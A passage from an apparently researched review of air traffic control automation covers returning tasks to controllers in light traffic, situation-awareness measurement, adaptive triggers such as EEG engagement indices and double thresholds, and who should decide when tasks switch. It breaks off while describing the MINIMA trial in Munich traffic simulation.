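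The result should not be taken as a general rule that automation should be used in light traffic. A tool for planning 20 minutes ahead takes up the controller's attention before it saves any, so using it competes with urgent work. A computer that resolved conflicts without the controller would not take up that attention.

Homola's thesis, *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, compared people resolving conflicts by hand, people working interactively with an algorithm, and the algorithm resolving conflicts alone. It tested each arrangement at then-current traffic levels and at two and three times those levels. The results suggested that the automation brought significant safety benefits. Returning conflict resolution to controllers in light traffic could give up some of that benefit, unless they can do the task equally well in those conditions.

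### How light the light traffic was

None of this evidence clearly comes from the situation task return is meant for. Homola's lowest level was the ordinary traffic of the time. Controllers in the FAA study said the light simulations were closer to their normal traffic than the heavy ones were. Both studies compared ordinary traffic with a busier future because they were testing whether automation could help controllers cope with growth. A controller with four aircraft on the screen at three in the morning is in a different situation from one with ordinary afternoon traffic and time to plan.

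The benefit that the FAA researchers found in light traffic might therefore disappear in very light traffic. With four aircraft, there may be nothing to plan, and a controller could find any conflict unaided. Withdrawing the tool would then do almost no harm, but it might not help much either, because a few minutes spent searching for conflicts among four aircraft may not keep a controller alert for an hour.

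The FAA researchers also kept the automation constant within each simulation, so their results show how controllers worked with each level of help but not how they handled a change between levels. A controller who suddenly has to search for conflicts after an hour of automation may be less aware of the traffic than one who has worked by hand from the start. The Dutch adaptive schedule is closer to the proposal in this respect, but its reported benefit was lower workload, which does not show that a controller would have noticed a failing advisor any sooner.

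The case for withdrawing automation in light traffic is therefore weaker than it first appears. The Dutch work supports this timing, since an advisor that switched on and off with traffic compared well with one that stayed on. The American work shows that the same timing could be wrong for a different tool. Some of the contrast may come from the choice of measure, because the American workload findings are based on ratings and the Dutch finding on physiological measures.

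Withdrawing only part of the automation may not avoid the problem. In one of their overall comparisons, Willems and Heiney found that awareness was lower with limited automation than with either paper strips or the full tool. The comparison is imperfect, because limited automation also replaced paper with an electronic display, but it suggests that reducing automation does not always increase the controller's awareness. A system that dropped from full to limited automation in quiet periods might take away the planning tool without giving the controller the close knowledge of the traffic that comes from doing the whole job by hand.

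## Which tasks to return, and the effect on situation awareness

Some tasks may keep a controller more aware of the traffic than others. Accepting an aircraft from the next sector may take only a keystroke, whereas searching for conflicts means comparing routes and altitudes across the whole screen. To compare such tasks, researchers have to measure both how much people know about the traffic and how well they handle it.

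### Measuring what people know about the traffic

The best-known method of measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed. Researchers freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays, ask the participant about the traffic and compare the answers with the simulator's records. Participants do not know when a freeze is coming, so they cannot prepare by memorising the screen.

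The questions cover the three parts of situation awareness. For one aircraft on approach to an airport, they might be:

| Part of awareness | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Perception | How fast is this aircraft flying? |
| Comprehension | Which other aircraft is it in conflict with now? |
| Projection | If nobody changes its instructions, which aircraft will land just ahead of it? |

*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a guide on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, explains how researchers use the method with controllers. Each time the simulation freezes, they first ask the controller to mark each aircraft's position on a sector map. Researchers can check answers about speed or position against the simulator's records. For questions about projection, an experienced observer has to judge what someone with perfect knowledge of the traffic would expect. Missing answers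 count as wrong.

The guide also covers objections to the method. Stopping the simulation may disturb the awareness that researchers want to measure, and the questions may affect what controllers look at when it resumes. Scoring every aircraft equally also penalizes controllers for forgetting aircraft that need no further attention, which may be a sensible way to work. In one experiment, controllers recalled twice as much about "hot" aircraft, which they had been controlling closely, as about "cold" ones.

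This makes low scores under automation hard to interpret. If the computer issues all the clearances, the controller is not handling any aircraft, so all of them may become cold. Forgetting their details would do no harm while the computer worked, but could be dangerous if it failed.

### Switching each stage on and off

The engineer David Kaber and colleagues compared the four stages of automation using Multitask, a simplified simulation of approach control, in which controllers guide arriving aircraft towards an airport. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), a NASA report, measured performance and workload. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) added a test of awareness and used a more detailed version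 of the simulation. The automation of each stage differed between the two experiments.

| Stage | Automation in the 2002 experiment | Automation in the 2005 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moved a small viewing window around the radar screen to find aircraft | Briefly showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination |
| Analysing it | Listed all aircraft in random order, with their speeds and possible collisions | Listed all aircraft and showed which were in conflict |
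| Deciding | Ranked aircraft by which the participant should clear first | Warned of conflicts and recommended how to resolve them |
| Acting | Cleared an aircraft after one click instead of two | Handed aircraft near the airports to a simulated tower, which kept them apart |

The main part of the 2002 experiment had 40 students. Eight worked by hand throughout, and the other 32 formed four groups of eight, each with automation for a different stage. In two 20-minute trials, the students had to find aircraft and clear them to land before the aircraft collided or reached the centre of the screen. Five or six aircraft were present at a time, and clearing each one took at least 30 seconds.

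The students also had to watch a gauge and correct its pointer. The researchers used their scores on this task to judge how busy they were. When a student's score fell more than one standard deviation below their average in training, the automation came on at the end of that minute. When it rose one standard deviation above the average, the student went back to working by hand. An experimenter secretly made each switch without warning the students. The automation ran about 26 percent of the time on average.

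This was closer to adaptive aiding than to task return, because the students mostly worked by hand. The number of aircraft also stayed about the same, so the automation switched on and off in response to workload rather than light traffic. Still, the minutes after it switched off resemble those after a task is returned, so they give some idea of how well people take one back.

Students with automated acting did best in those minutes. In the second trial, they cleared a significantly larger share of aircraft by hand than students who had never had automation. They also seemed to do better than the other groups while the automation was on, although that difference was only a trend. Help with the second click may have given them time to develop a better strategy, which they could keep using when the help stopped.

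Automated analysis was the least successful. While it was on, students did significantly worse on the gauge task than those with automated information gathering or acting. They also did worse than when they cleared aircraft by hand. The researchers thought the table of aircraft held the students' attention as they tried to work out the best clearing order. Automated analysis also kept the trigger from working as intended, because the trigger was designed on the assumption that automation would free up attention. A student whose gauge score fell further when the automation came on was unlikely to score well enough to get the task back.

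The researchers concluded that people adapt better when the automation that switches on and off handles gathering information or acting than when it handles analysis or decisions. However, students in the gathering and acting groups had five aircraft on the screen at a time, while those in the analysis and decision groups had six. The researchers chose these numbers to even out the workload, after a pilot test in which four people rated it. If the workloads were still unequal, the extra aircraft could explain some of the difference.

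The experiment also compared particular tools as well as stages of thinking. A table in random order is a clumsy aid for analysing traffic, and a clear warning beside two aircraft might have needed much less attention. The result is therefore better evidence against tools that take a lot of reading than against ever returning analysis to a controller.

The finding suggests returning information-gathering and action tasks first, because people seem able to take them back with little trouble. The NASA researchers did not measure how much controllers knew about the traffic, so an easy switch does not show that they know more about it.

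### What people knew when a task came back

Measuring awareness in air traffic simulations had already proved difficult. Perry and colleagues cite two 2003 studies, by McClernon and by Nunes, in which SAGAT scores did not differ between controlling traffic with and without automated help. The scores may have missed real differences because some questions were about aircraft that no longer mattered. Also in 2003, Hauss and Eyferth tried giving more weight to the aircraft most relevant at the time, and confirmed that controllers remembered more about these than about the rest.

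Perry and colleagues used a similar approach. At each freeze, an experimenter chose the three most important aircraft, starting with any in conflict, and marked their positions on a drawing of the radar screen. The participant then answered nine questions about each aircraft, three for each part of situation awareness. Because the drawing showed the aircraft's positions, participants did not have to remember them.

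Eight people each did two trials with each kind of automation and two entirely by hand. Each trial had 30 minutes of traffic and three freezes, with about 20 minutes for questions. The gauge task again triggered the automation.

Perception was significantly better in trials with automated information gathering than in any others, including those done entirely by hand. This automation regularly showed participants each aircraft's speed, route and destination, which they otherwise had to request. Returning this task to controllers would therefore give them more to do but could make them less aware of the traffic, even if they found the switch easy.

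Working entirely by hand did not improve perception compared with any form of automation. This counts against the assumption behind task return, that people know the traffic better when they handle it themselves. The best support for that assumption is that, in the trials with automation, participants' comprehension of the traffic was slightly better during manual periods than during automated ones, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

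The number of questions may make these results look more certain than they are. The researchers seem to have analysed each freeze separately, which would have given them up to 240 scores from only eight people. More freezes cannot make up for having so few people, because each person may have reacted differently to a particular tool.

The weighted questions revealed a difference in awareness between the kinds of automation. *Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing* (Kaber, Perry and colleagues, 2006) compares this experiment with an earlier pilot, in which eight other people answered ordinary SAGAT questions. The pilot found no significant difference. The weighted questions may have made the test more sensitive, although the change of participants could also have affected the result.

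In the manual periods after the automation switched off, participants landed more aircraft safely if it had been gathering or analysing information than if it had been deciding or acting. Perry and colleagues suggested that people who had been following recommendations needed time to get used to finding conflicts themselves. A controller might have the same difficulty if the computer suddenly returned the whole job of resolving conflicts.

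The poor result for acting may differ from that of the 2002 experiment, in which students with automated acting did best when working by hand, because the returned tasks were very different. The students in 2002 only had to start making a second click, while participants in 2005 lost the help of a tower that had been looking after every aircraft near the airports. The amount of work returned, and how much the person needs to know to do it, may matter more than which stage the work belongs to.

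Awareness may also affect how quickly people notice a failure. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a Texas Tech dissertation, measured how long people took to detect upcoming collisions when the automation was unreliable. They took significantly longer when the automation did more than gather information, and those who were less aware of aircraft altitudes and destinations did worse. This supports keeping controllers involved in the stages after information gathering, but does not show that a short spell of manual work would be enough.

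### Returning part of a task

A designer can also return part of a task and let the computer keep the rest. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe ten levels of automation, separate from Sheridan's ten steps, that divide work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Five of the levels show the main ways of dividing the work after monitoring.

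| Level | Who generates options | Who selects one | Who implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Human | Computer |
| Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In supervisory control, the human mainly watches the computer work. Switching from that to a rigid system gives the human back only the choice between the computer's options. Switching to batch processing gives back all the planning, while the computer still carries out the plan.

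Thirty students tested all ten levels of automation by removing coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to do everything by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the task three times and asked SAGAT questions to measure situation awareness.

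Students completed the most tasks when they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together. With the rigid system, in which the computer generated the options and the student chose one, they did about as well as when the computer both generated the options and chose. Returning only the choice to controllers might therefore do little harm to performance. But it may not help much either, since a controller can pick the first option on a list without thinking about the traffic.

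In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber reported results for awareness and recovery from failures, apparently from the same experiment. Automating implementation helped while the automation worked but made recovery harder when it failed. This is a good reason to consider returning implementation to controllers, even though it may seem to be the part of the job that needs the least thought. The failures also resembled a badly handled task return, since the students suddenly had to do everything by hand.

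Students had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer selected the option, perhaps because having fewer decisions to make left them more time to watch the screen. Returning decisions to a controller might therefore reduce awareness, at least in a busy task like this one. In light traffic, a controller has more spare time and might be able to make decisions without neglecting the rest of the screen, but the experiment did not test this.

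Giving people back even a small part of a task can also make them worse at their other work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots did a targeting task by hand, with full automation, or with partial automation that left them only the decision to release the weapon. They also did a tracking task by hand. Their tracking was worst when they did all the targeting themselves, but it also differed between partial and full automation.

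In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) tested how the level of automation interacts with the share of time it is on. Participants did a similar control task with automation on for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Low-level automation gave the best performance, but intermediate levels gave the highest situation awareness. The extra awareness did not improve performance or lower workload.

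Performance in normal traffic may therefore be a poor measure of situation awareness, as in the FAA simulation. Researchers who measured only performance could wrongly conclude that returning a task had no effect.

Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with thirty participants. The share of time under automation mainly affected workload and how well people did a second monitoring task, and it had little effect on awareness compared with the level of automation. Giving controllers more time working by hand may therefore improve their awareness less than changing what the automation does while it is on.

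### Choosing a task for an approach sector

Suppose a computer runs an approach sector by accepting aircraft, issuing clearances, and finding and resolving conflicts. In a quiet half hour, five aircraft arrive, and each needs four instructions to descend, slow down or turn. The amount of work the controller gets depends greatly on which of these tasks the computer returns.

| Returned task | Work in the half hour | If the controller makes a mistake |
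|---|---|---|
| Accepting aircraft | Five brief actions | The aircraft waits for acceptance, and the neighbouring controller may call |
| Issuing clearances | Twenty instructions | The computer can check for a conflict and warn the controller |
| Finding conflicts | Continual searching, perhaps with nothing to find | The controller may miss a conflict unless the computer keeps checking |
| Resolving conflicts | Nothing, unless a conflict arises | Two aircraft may come too close |

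Accepting aircraft is the safest task to return, and it makes the controller look at each arrival at least once. But five keystrokes in half an hour are unlikely to keep the controller involved, and a controller could accept an aircraft without noticing anything but its call sign.

Resolving conflicts requires the most thought, but it is a poor choice as the only task to return. The controller might have nothing to do for half an hour and then have to solve an urgent problem in traffic that the computer had been watching. In the 2005 experiment, people who had been using a decision aid also managed fewer safe landings after it switched off.

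Finding conflicts gives controllers practice in the search they would need to do if the computer's search failed. It is also the hardest of these tasks to return safely, because there may be no obvious sign that a controller has missed a conflict. The computer could make this safer by searching in the background and warning controllers about conflicts they had not noticed, but controllers who knew about the backup might search less carefully.

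Issuing clearances is therefore the best task to return first. It gives the controller something to do for every aircraft, while the computer continues to look for conflicts. It also fits the evidence that people can take back a small share of the actions without difficulty, and that they recover less well from failures when the computer carries out all of them. Each instruction would make the controller look at an aircraft's altitude, speed and route, so fewer aircraft would become cold.

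How much of this task to return is harder to settle. If the controller only reads out clearances that the computer has written, they may stop thinking about them. It would probably be better if the controller chose the routine descents, speeds and turns, and the computer checked each one. The batch processing results support having people do the planning, although there the computer carried out the plan. The higher awareness under automated selection is evidence against giving the controller these choices. In light traffic, the controller should at least have time to think about each instruction.

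The most direct objection comes from a 1995 study by Laois and Giannacourou, which the NASA report describes. They tested people in an air traffic control simulation and surveyed expert controllers. Performance fell when automation predicted conflicts and recommended clearances, and the controllers surveyed favoured automating only data gathering and communication. The computer would then send clearances, while the controller would always find and resolve conflicts. If this could be done safely, there would be less need to return tasks at all. But where the computer normally finds and resolves conflicts too, the controller may not be ready to take over the conflict search at once. Issuing clearances first would give them a chance to get to know the traffic.

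## When the switch happens and who decides it

A designer who decides to return clearances in light traffic must also choose a trigger, the measurement or event that makes the system change who does the task. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, writes triggers as if-then rules. In one example, which amounts to task return, the automation hands a function to the human if the operator's estimated workload falls below a set value. The system has to estimate that workload from other data or use a different trigger.

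| What the system uses | A possible rule | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | Return clearances at four aircraft or fewer | Four awkward flights can be more work than eight easy ones |
| A schedule or workload model | Return them after 40 minutes of automation | The traffic or the controller may differ from what the designer expected |
| The controller's performance | Return them when the controller misses too many faults | In a quiet sector there may be almost nothing to score |
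| Brain or body signals | Return them when a measure of engagement falls | The signal may have changed for another reason |
| Quality of decisions | Take them back after a poor decision | The controller may have a plan that the computer cannot see |

### Aircraft counts, schedules and models

The aircraft count is the easiest trigger to build because the system already tracks every flight. Inagaki groups it with other "critical-event" triggers, which respond to events in the work and not to the state of the person. He warns that the same event may create very different workloads for two operators. When the trigger is used to return tasks, a low count suggests that the controller has room for another task, but it does not show whether they need one. The system would treat a controller who sat down five minutes ago the same as one who has been watching for two hours.

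A schedule can account for time spent watching, as the 40-minute rule in the 1996 experiment did. In the NASA-funded study *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) notes that predictable changes make a task less likely to bounce back and forth and operators less likely to lose track of who is doing it. But a schedule works badly when events are unpredictable, and in a real sector a rush of arrivals may begin just as the 40 minutes are up. The designer could combine the two triggers, returning clearances after 40 minutes only if there are four aircraft or fewer and no rush is due.

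More elaborate models calculate workload from the tasks themselves. Inagaki describes one that treats the pilot as a single clerk serving a queue of displays that need attention. Another approach is based on whether two tasks draw on the same mental resources, since two spatial tasks interfere with each other more than a spatial task and a verbal one. Such models can predict overload. However, people differ in spare capacity, so a rule designed for the average operator may not suit those with plenty left or those already at their limit.

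### How double thresholds prevent rapid switching

Any trigger that compares a changing number with a fixed threshold can switch too often. Suppose the computer issues clearances ("on") when there are six or more aircraft, and the controller issues them otherwise. The system counts the aircraft once a minute for eight minutes.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
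| Aircraft | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Help on at 6 or more | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off | Off | On |
| Help off at 4 or fewer, on at 8 or more | On | On | On | On | On | Off | Off | On |

The task passes between the controller and the automation six times with one threshold, although the traffic has barely changed, but only twice with two thresholds and the automation on at the start. With two thresholds, counts of five, six and seven don't trigger a switch. A home thermostat also uses two thresholds, so that the heating doesn't keep turning on and off around a single temperature.

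Using two thresholds instead of one slows the response. The controller gets the task in minute 6 rather than minute 2. Help can also be delayed when traffic rises. If traffic climbed from four aircraft to seven and stayed there, the automation would take the task back at six aircraft with a single threshold, but with two the controller would be left without help indefinitely.

Helping the controller too late is worse than returning tasks too late, so the upper threshold should be no higher than necessary. In this example, turning help off at four and on again at six would also produce only two switches, and help would start sooner when traffic rises steadily.

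Designers can also make the system average its readings, wait until a change has lasted, or keep each arrangement for a minimum time. All of these cause some delay, but a minimum time may be especially useful when tasks return to the controller. The laboratory participants who caught more failures had first done ten minutes of manual work, whereas a controller who gets clearances back for one minute will hardly have looked at the traffic before losing them again.

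Tests may need to be long to show whether a system's level of automation stabilises. Lagu's Purdue University dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, tracked that level over time and found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes. Many experiments on triggers have used much shorter trials.

### The operator's performance

A performance trigger adapts to the person doing the work, but its weakness is that poor performance can have opposite causes. In the 1996 experiment, the researchers attributed it to underinvolvement and responded by giving people a task back. In Montgomery's experiments, the computer took a task away because the researchers attributed poor performance to overload. Each response makes sense if the researchers were right about the cause. An automatic system in a control room would need other information, such as the amount of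 traffic, to distinguish underinvolvement from overload.

In Montgomery's study, students controlled the water levels in two reservoirs while watching four gauges and clicking on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges. One trigger made it take over when a reservoir went outside its limits. A joint trigger also made it take over when students became slow to click on the bar or missed more than 10 percent of the gauge signals.

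In the first experiment, with 17 students, the joint trigger improved results on the gauges, but mostly because the computer did that task more often. Control of the reservoirs did not improve significantly, so freeing people from one task does not guarantee that they will do another better.

The second experiment, with 18 students, compared an immediate trigger with one that waited until performance had stayed beyond its limit for two display updates in a row. With the delay, the computer handled the gauges for about 45 updates per trial instead of 57, and responses to gauge signals fell only from 93 to 92 percent. Students also scored more points with the slower trigger, but the scoring favoured manual work, and the advantage was no longer significant after Montgomery corrected for this. The short wait seems to have done little harm to performance here, which is encouraging for anyone trying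 to prevent rapid switching.

Montgomery found essentially no performance advantage in checking for underload as well as overload. But each trial lasted less than ten minutes, which was probably too short for vigilance to decline, so the result is weak evidence against returning tasks to controllers.

Performance measures also arrive late, because the person has to do badly before the system can respond. Researchers sometimes get an earlier warning from a less important second task, such as the gauge task in Kaber's experiments, since people tend to neglect it first. The problem is harder when a controller has little to do, because there is no performance to measure if the computer is doing everything and nothing has failed. The system could insert artificial faults, but the controller would then have to deal with false problems on a display of real aircraft.

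### Brain and body signals

Brain signals can be recorded even when a controller is doing little that others can see, which makes them attractive for quiet periods. Researchers record them with an electroencephalogram, or EEG, which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They measure the power, or strength, of this activity in different frequency bands. Theta waves repeat about four to eight times a second, alpha waves about eight to thirteen times, and beta waves faster than that.

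In the 1990s, Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA combined the three bands in an engagement index:

**Engagement index = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)**

Beta power tends to rise when people are paying attention, while alpha and theta power tend to rise when they are relaxed or drowsy. If beta is 6, alpha 7 and theta 5, the index is 6 ÷ (7 + 5), or 0.5. If beta then falls to 4.5 while alpha rises to 9 and theta to 6, the index drops to 0.3.

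The index can drive a feedback loop in which the computer keeps recalculating it and comparing it with the person's baseline. When the index falls below the baseline, the computer returns a task to the person. The extra work should make the person more engaged and raise the index. Once the index is above the baseline, the computer takes the task back. Engineers call this negative feedback because the system counteracts each change. With positive feedback, it would give more work to people who were already engaged and take work away from those who were losing focus.

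Of these triggers, this one is closest to the idea of task return, but it is prone to rapid switching because a successful return removes the reason for the return. Montgomery reports that in 1998 Freeman and colleagues compared two ways of using EEG measures of arousal. People tracked a target better when the computer responded to whether arousal was rising or falling than when it used a fixed level. Better tracking does not show that people would notice more automation failures.

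The meaning of the index is also uncertain. The formula treats higher theta power as a sign of lower engagement, but *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier studies in which theta power rose as tasks became harder. The effect depends partly on where the electrodes are. If a designer chose the wrong sites, the system could classify hard work as drowsiness and return a task to a controller who was already struggling.

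Heart rate is easier to record, but it also has drawbacks as a trigger. Lagu compared heart rate with performance as the trigger, and transferring a whole function with transferring part of it. Combining heart rate with partial transfer led to nearly 114 percent more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. A designer therefore cannot choose the trigger without considering how much of the function it will transfer. Inagaki adds that sensors may react to momentary fluctuations, and that some operators may not want a machine constantly monitoring their bodies.

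Aricò and colleagues tested an EEG trigger in a realistic air traffic simulation with twelve students near the end of their three-year controller training in Toulouse. Unlike task return, which responds to low workload, the system stepped in when it detected high workload. It then showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, hid aircraft irrelevant to the sector and made collision alerts more noticeable. When workload fell, the display went back to normal.

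The researchers first calibrated the system for each student with three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard. It used theta waves from the front of the head and alpha waves from further back, and distinguished the two samples about 75 percent of the time. During the main test it averaged the readings over 30 seconds, a compromise between following changes in workload and avoiding too much switching.

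Each student then handled two comparable 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive help available and one without. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The help came on more often in the hard period, as intended, and the EEG measure of workload in that period was significantly lower than in the scenario without help. In the easy period, the help made no significant difference to workload.

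The same EEG index both triggered the automation and measured its effect on workload, which makes the measured drop in workload less convincing. The students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly, but their response times, which were measured independently of the EEG, were significantly better with the adaptive system.

The researchers wanted the help off when workload was low, partly to avoid underload. But the students controlled the traffic throughout, so turning the help off restored an ordinary display without giving them a new task. The experiment did not test whether they would notice a fault in automation. A designer could reverse the rule and return clearances when the workload reading was low, but a controller can have low workload and still be alert. The later MINIMA trial used a vigilance score instead.

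### Waiting for a poor decision

Most workload triggers react to work that has already become difficult. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, tried to trigger automation earlier by detecting decisions that would create more work later. A study of real conflict alerts gave them a reason to expect this to help, since controllers' solutions set off further alerts about half the time.

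Their system projected every aircraft forward in a straight line and counted the pairs that would come within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. It repeated the count after each instruction. It also worked out what would happen under four alternatives: turning either aircraft in the conflict left or right. If the participant's instruction added more conflicts than the best of these alternatives, the system recorded a "self-complicating" decision.

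After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the threshold, the computer proposed solutions for the next 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and if they did neither, the computer carried it out. The 18 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology who knew something about air traffic control but were not controllers. Each did one 15-minute run at each threshold and another without proposals, with the traffic moving at twice normal speed.

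A fuller analysis by IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, left out two participants who had performed much worse than the rest. With the strictest threshold, where a single poor decision was enough to trigger the proposals, they were available 24 percent of the time. Participants in this condition had significantly fewer conflict alerts than in any other, with a median of zero compared with two in each of the others. They also created fewer conflicts and gave fewer heading instructions than with the most lenient threshold or with no proposals.

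Participants were no less busy overall, because they gave fewer instructions but had to answer proposals. Total workload ratings showed no clear pattern. At stricter thresholds, mental demand seemed slightly lower, while effort and frustration seemed higher. Acceptance also seemed to fall, but not significantly, and participants still accepted about 85 percent of the proposals. So the evidence that the strict threshold improved the traffic is stronger than the evidence that participants disliked it.

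Their comments help explain the frustration. Participants sometimes sent two aircraft towards each other to solve an urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again shortly afterwards. The system assessed every instruction as if it were final, so it treated the first turn as a mistake. IJtsma and colleagues expected this problem to be worse for professional controllers, who probably make more elaborate plans.

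They concluded that adaptive help with decisions would be problematic unless computers became better at working out what people intend. They thought it would be more realistic to let the controller choose the level of help. They also suggested moving adaptive support to an earlier stage of the work, for example by showing all the conflicting pairs in one picture while leaving the decision entirely to the controller.

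A trigger based on the controller's decisions cannot determine when to return a task that the computer is doing alone, because the controller is making no decisions about that task. It could detect when a return is going badly, but if the computer took clearances back after the first apparent mistake, it might interrupt the kind of planning that returning tasks is meant to encourage.

### Machine, proposal or controller

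Whatever the trigger, the machine can make the switch and inform the controller, propose it and wait for approval, or leave the decision to the controller, as in adaptable automation. Many human factors researchers favour keeping final authority with the human, a principle they call human-centred automation.

People seem to keep better track of a task when they switch it to or from the computer themselves. In Montgomery's first experiment, students sometimes pressed a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges. Researchers call this a mode error, and it shows that the person has lost track of who is doing what.

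| Who moved the gauge task | Mode errors, as a share of updates under automation |
|---|---|
| The student, in both directions | 1.4 percent |
| The computer took it, and the student took it back | 6.1 percent |
| The computer, in both directions | 9.4 percent |

In the second experiment, Montgomery replaced the last arrangement with a signal for students to make the switch. If they ignored it, the display changed colour in stages from white to red. Students who moved the task themselves after a signal made no more mode errors than those whose computer took it over automatically. This suggests that signalling people to switch can prevent some of the confusion, although the comparison with fully automatic switching is across two experiments with different settings.

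In air traffic control, it would be more dangerous for the controller to think the computer is still issuing clearances after it has returned that task than to think the task has been returned when it hasn't.

One argument for letting the machine decide is that managing automation adds to a person's workload. Rouse pointed out that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with enough time to instruct and supervise an aid might be able to do the job without one. Inagaki reviews laboratory results that support each side. In one study, people managed resources more efficiently if they could choose when to automate a tracking task. In another, leaving the choice to people was less useful when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly.

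Automatic switching does not entirely remove the burden on controllers, because the trigger that turns the automation on and off can also fail. Controllers who do not trust the trigger have to watch it as well as the automation.

Rouse's argument is also much weaker for task return than for adaptive aiding. A controller in light traffic normally has time to read a proposal and answer it. They may also have information that isn't in the system, such as that a colleague is about to take over or that a pilot has just reported a problem. There is therefore little reason to return the task without the controller's approval.

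### What people want to control

Cristina Bubb-Lewis and Mark Scerbo tested whether people who like being in charge resist automatic switching more than others. Their experiment appears in the collection edited by Scerbo and Mouloua. They chose 64 students who had scored high or low on a questionnaire about desire for control. The students planned trips with a "talking" computer partner, which was really an experimenter in the next room. If a student did nothing for 30 seconds, the partner took over the next step.

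Desire for control had no effect on how well the students did or how helpful they found the computer. But when they could not communicate with the computer at all, students with a high desire for control enjoyed the task less than the others. Restricting communication also made students more than 20 percent less efficient. Being able to ask the computer questions may be more useful than matching the authority to someone's personality. But a mistake in a travel plan does little harm, and these students had no professional responsibility to defend.

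Controllers do have such a responsibility, and their acceptance matters because they can ignore or work around a tool they dislike. Hilburn and Flynn (2001) held focus groups at seven European control centres. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson cite that work in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, where they call acceptance crucial to introducing any new technology in air traffic management and describe controllers as very selective about the automated help they will take. *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety* (2022) also cites Hilburn and Flynn on operators' resistance and scepticism.

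Svensson, Forsell and Lundberg (2021), in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, found that controllers expected more automation to improve safety, provided it worked as it should. They feared losing their skills and their awareness of the traffic if their job became monitoring the system and taking over when it failed. Task return addresses those fears, so controllers might welcome it more than a tool that takes decisions away from them. Svensson and colleagues suggested designing for the qualities controllers value in teamwork, such as adaptability and having each partner check the other's performance.

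None of this shows that controllers would use an adaptable system well. Focus groups and surveys record what people think of automation, and a controller who wants the right to take work back may not use it on a quiet night.

### When the controller does not notice the need

The main objection to leaving the choice to controllers is that losing vigilance may also make them less likely to notice that they need more work. They may feel comfortable, or feel tired and want to do less. Inagaki describes an experiment that gives this objection some support. People who became fatigued while doing several tasks were less likely to turn on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. The experiment involved handing work over rather than taking it back, but both require a tired person to recognise the problem and act on it.

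This is a good reason for the automation to propose returning a task, but not to force the return. An alert controller can accept the proposal or postpone it. If the controller doesn't reply, that is useful information, because someone who misses a clear message in light traffic may be missing other things too.

If a controller does not reply when the computer offers to return the task of issuing clearances, the computer should keep issuing them and alert a colleague or supervisor. Handing the task to a controller who has not responded could leave nobody in charge of the traffic. A missing reply can, however, justify moving a task from a person to the computer. Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond, which makes sense because the pilot may be unable to act.

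## The MINIMA trial of returning tasks when vigilance falls

The European project MINIMA tested a system that returned tasks to working controllers when their brain activity suggested that their vigilance had fallen. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, found that controllers had higher vigilance scores with this system than when the automation stayed at its highest level. But the same score also triggered the changes in automation, and the trial did not show that controllers would notice a failure any sooner.

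MINIMA stands for "Mitigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation." SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, funded the project, and the German Aerospace Center led it. BrainSigns, a company in Rome, had developed and patented the method behind the vigilance score. Four of the paper's ten authors worked for the company, including Aricò and Borghini, who had earlier tested an EEG trigger for high workload in Toulouse.

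### Two sessions of Munich traffic

The trial took place in Forlì, Italy, in November 2017, with 14 professional controllers from ENAV, the Italian air traffic control provider. They supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport, with about 60 arrivals and 30 departures an hour on two runways. A program called an arrival manager planned each arriving aircraft's path, worked out when it should descend or slow down, and sent the instructions. Controllers could add their own instructions with a mouse, but the researchers told them to step in only if two aircraft were at risk of coming too close. The simulation included very few such conflicts.

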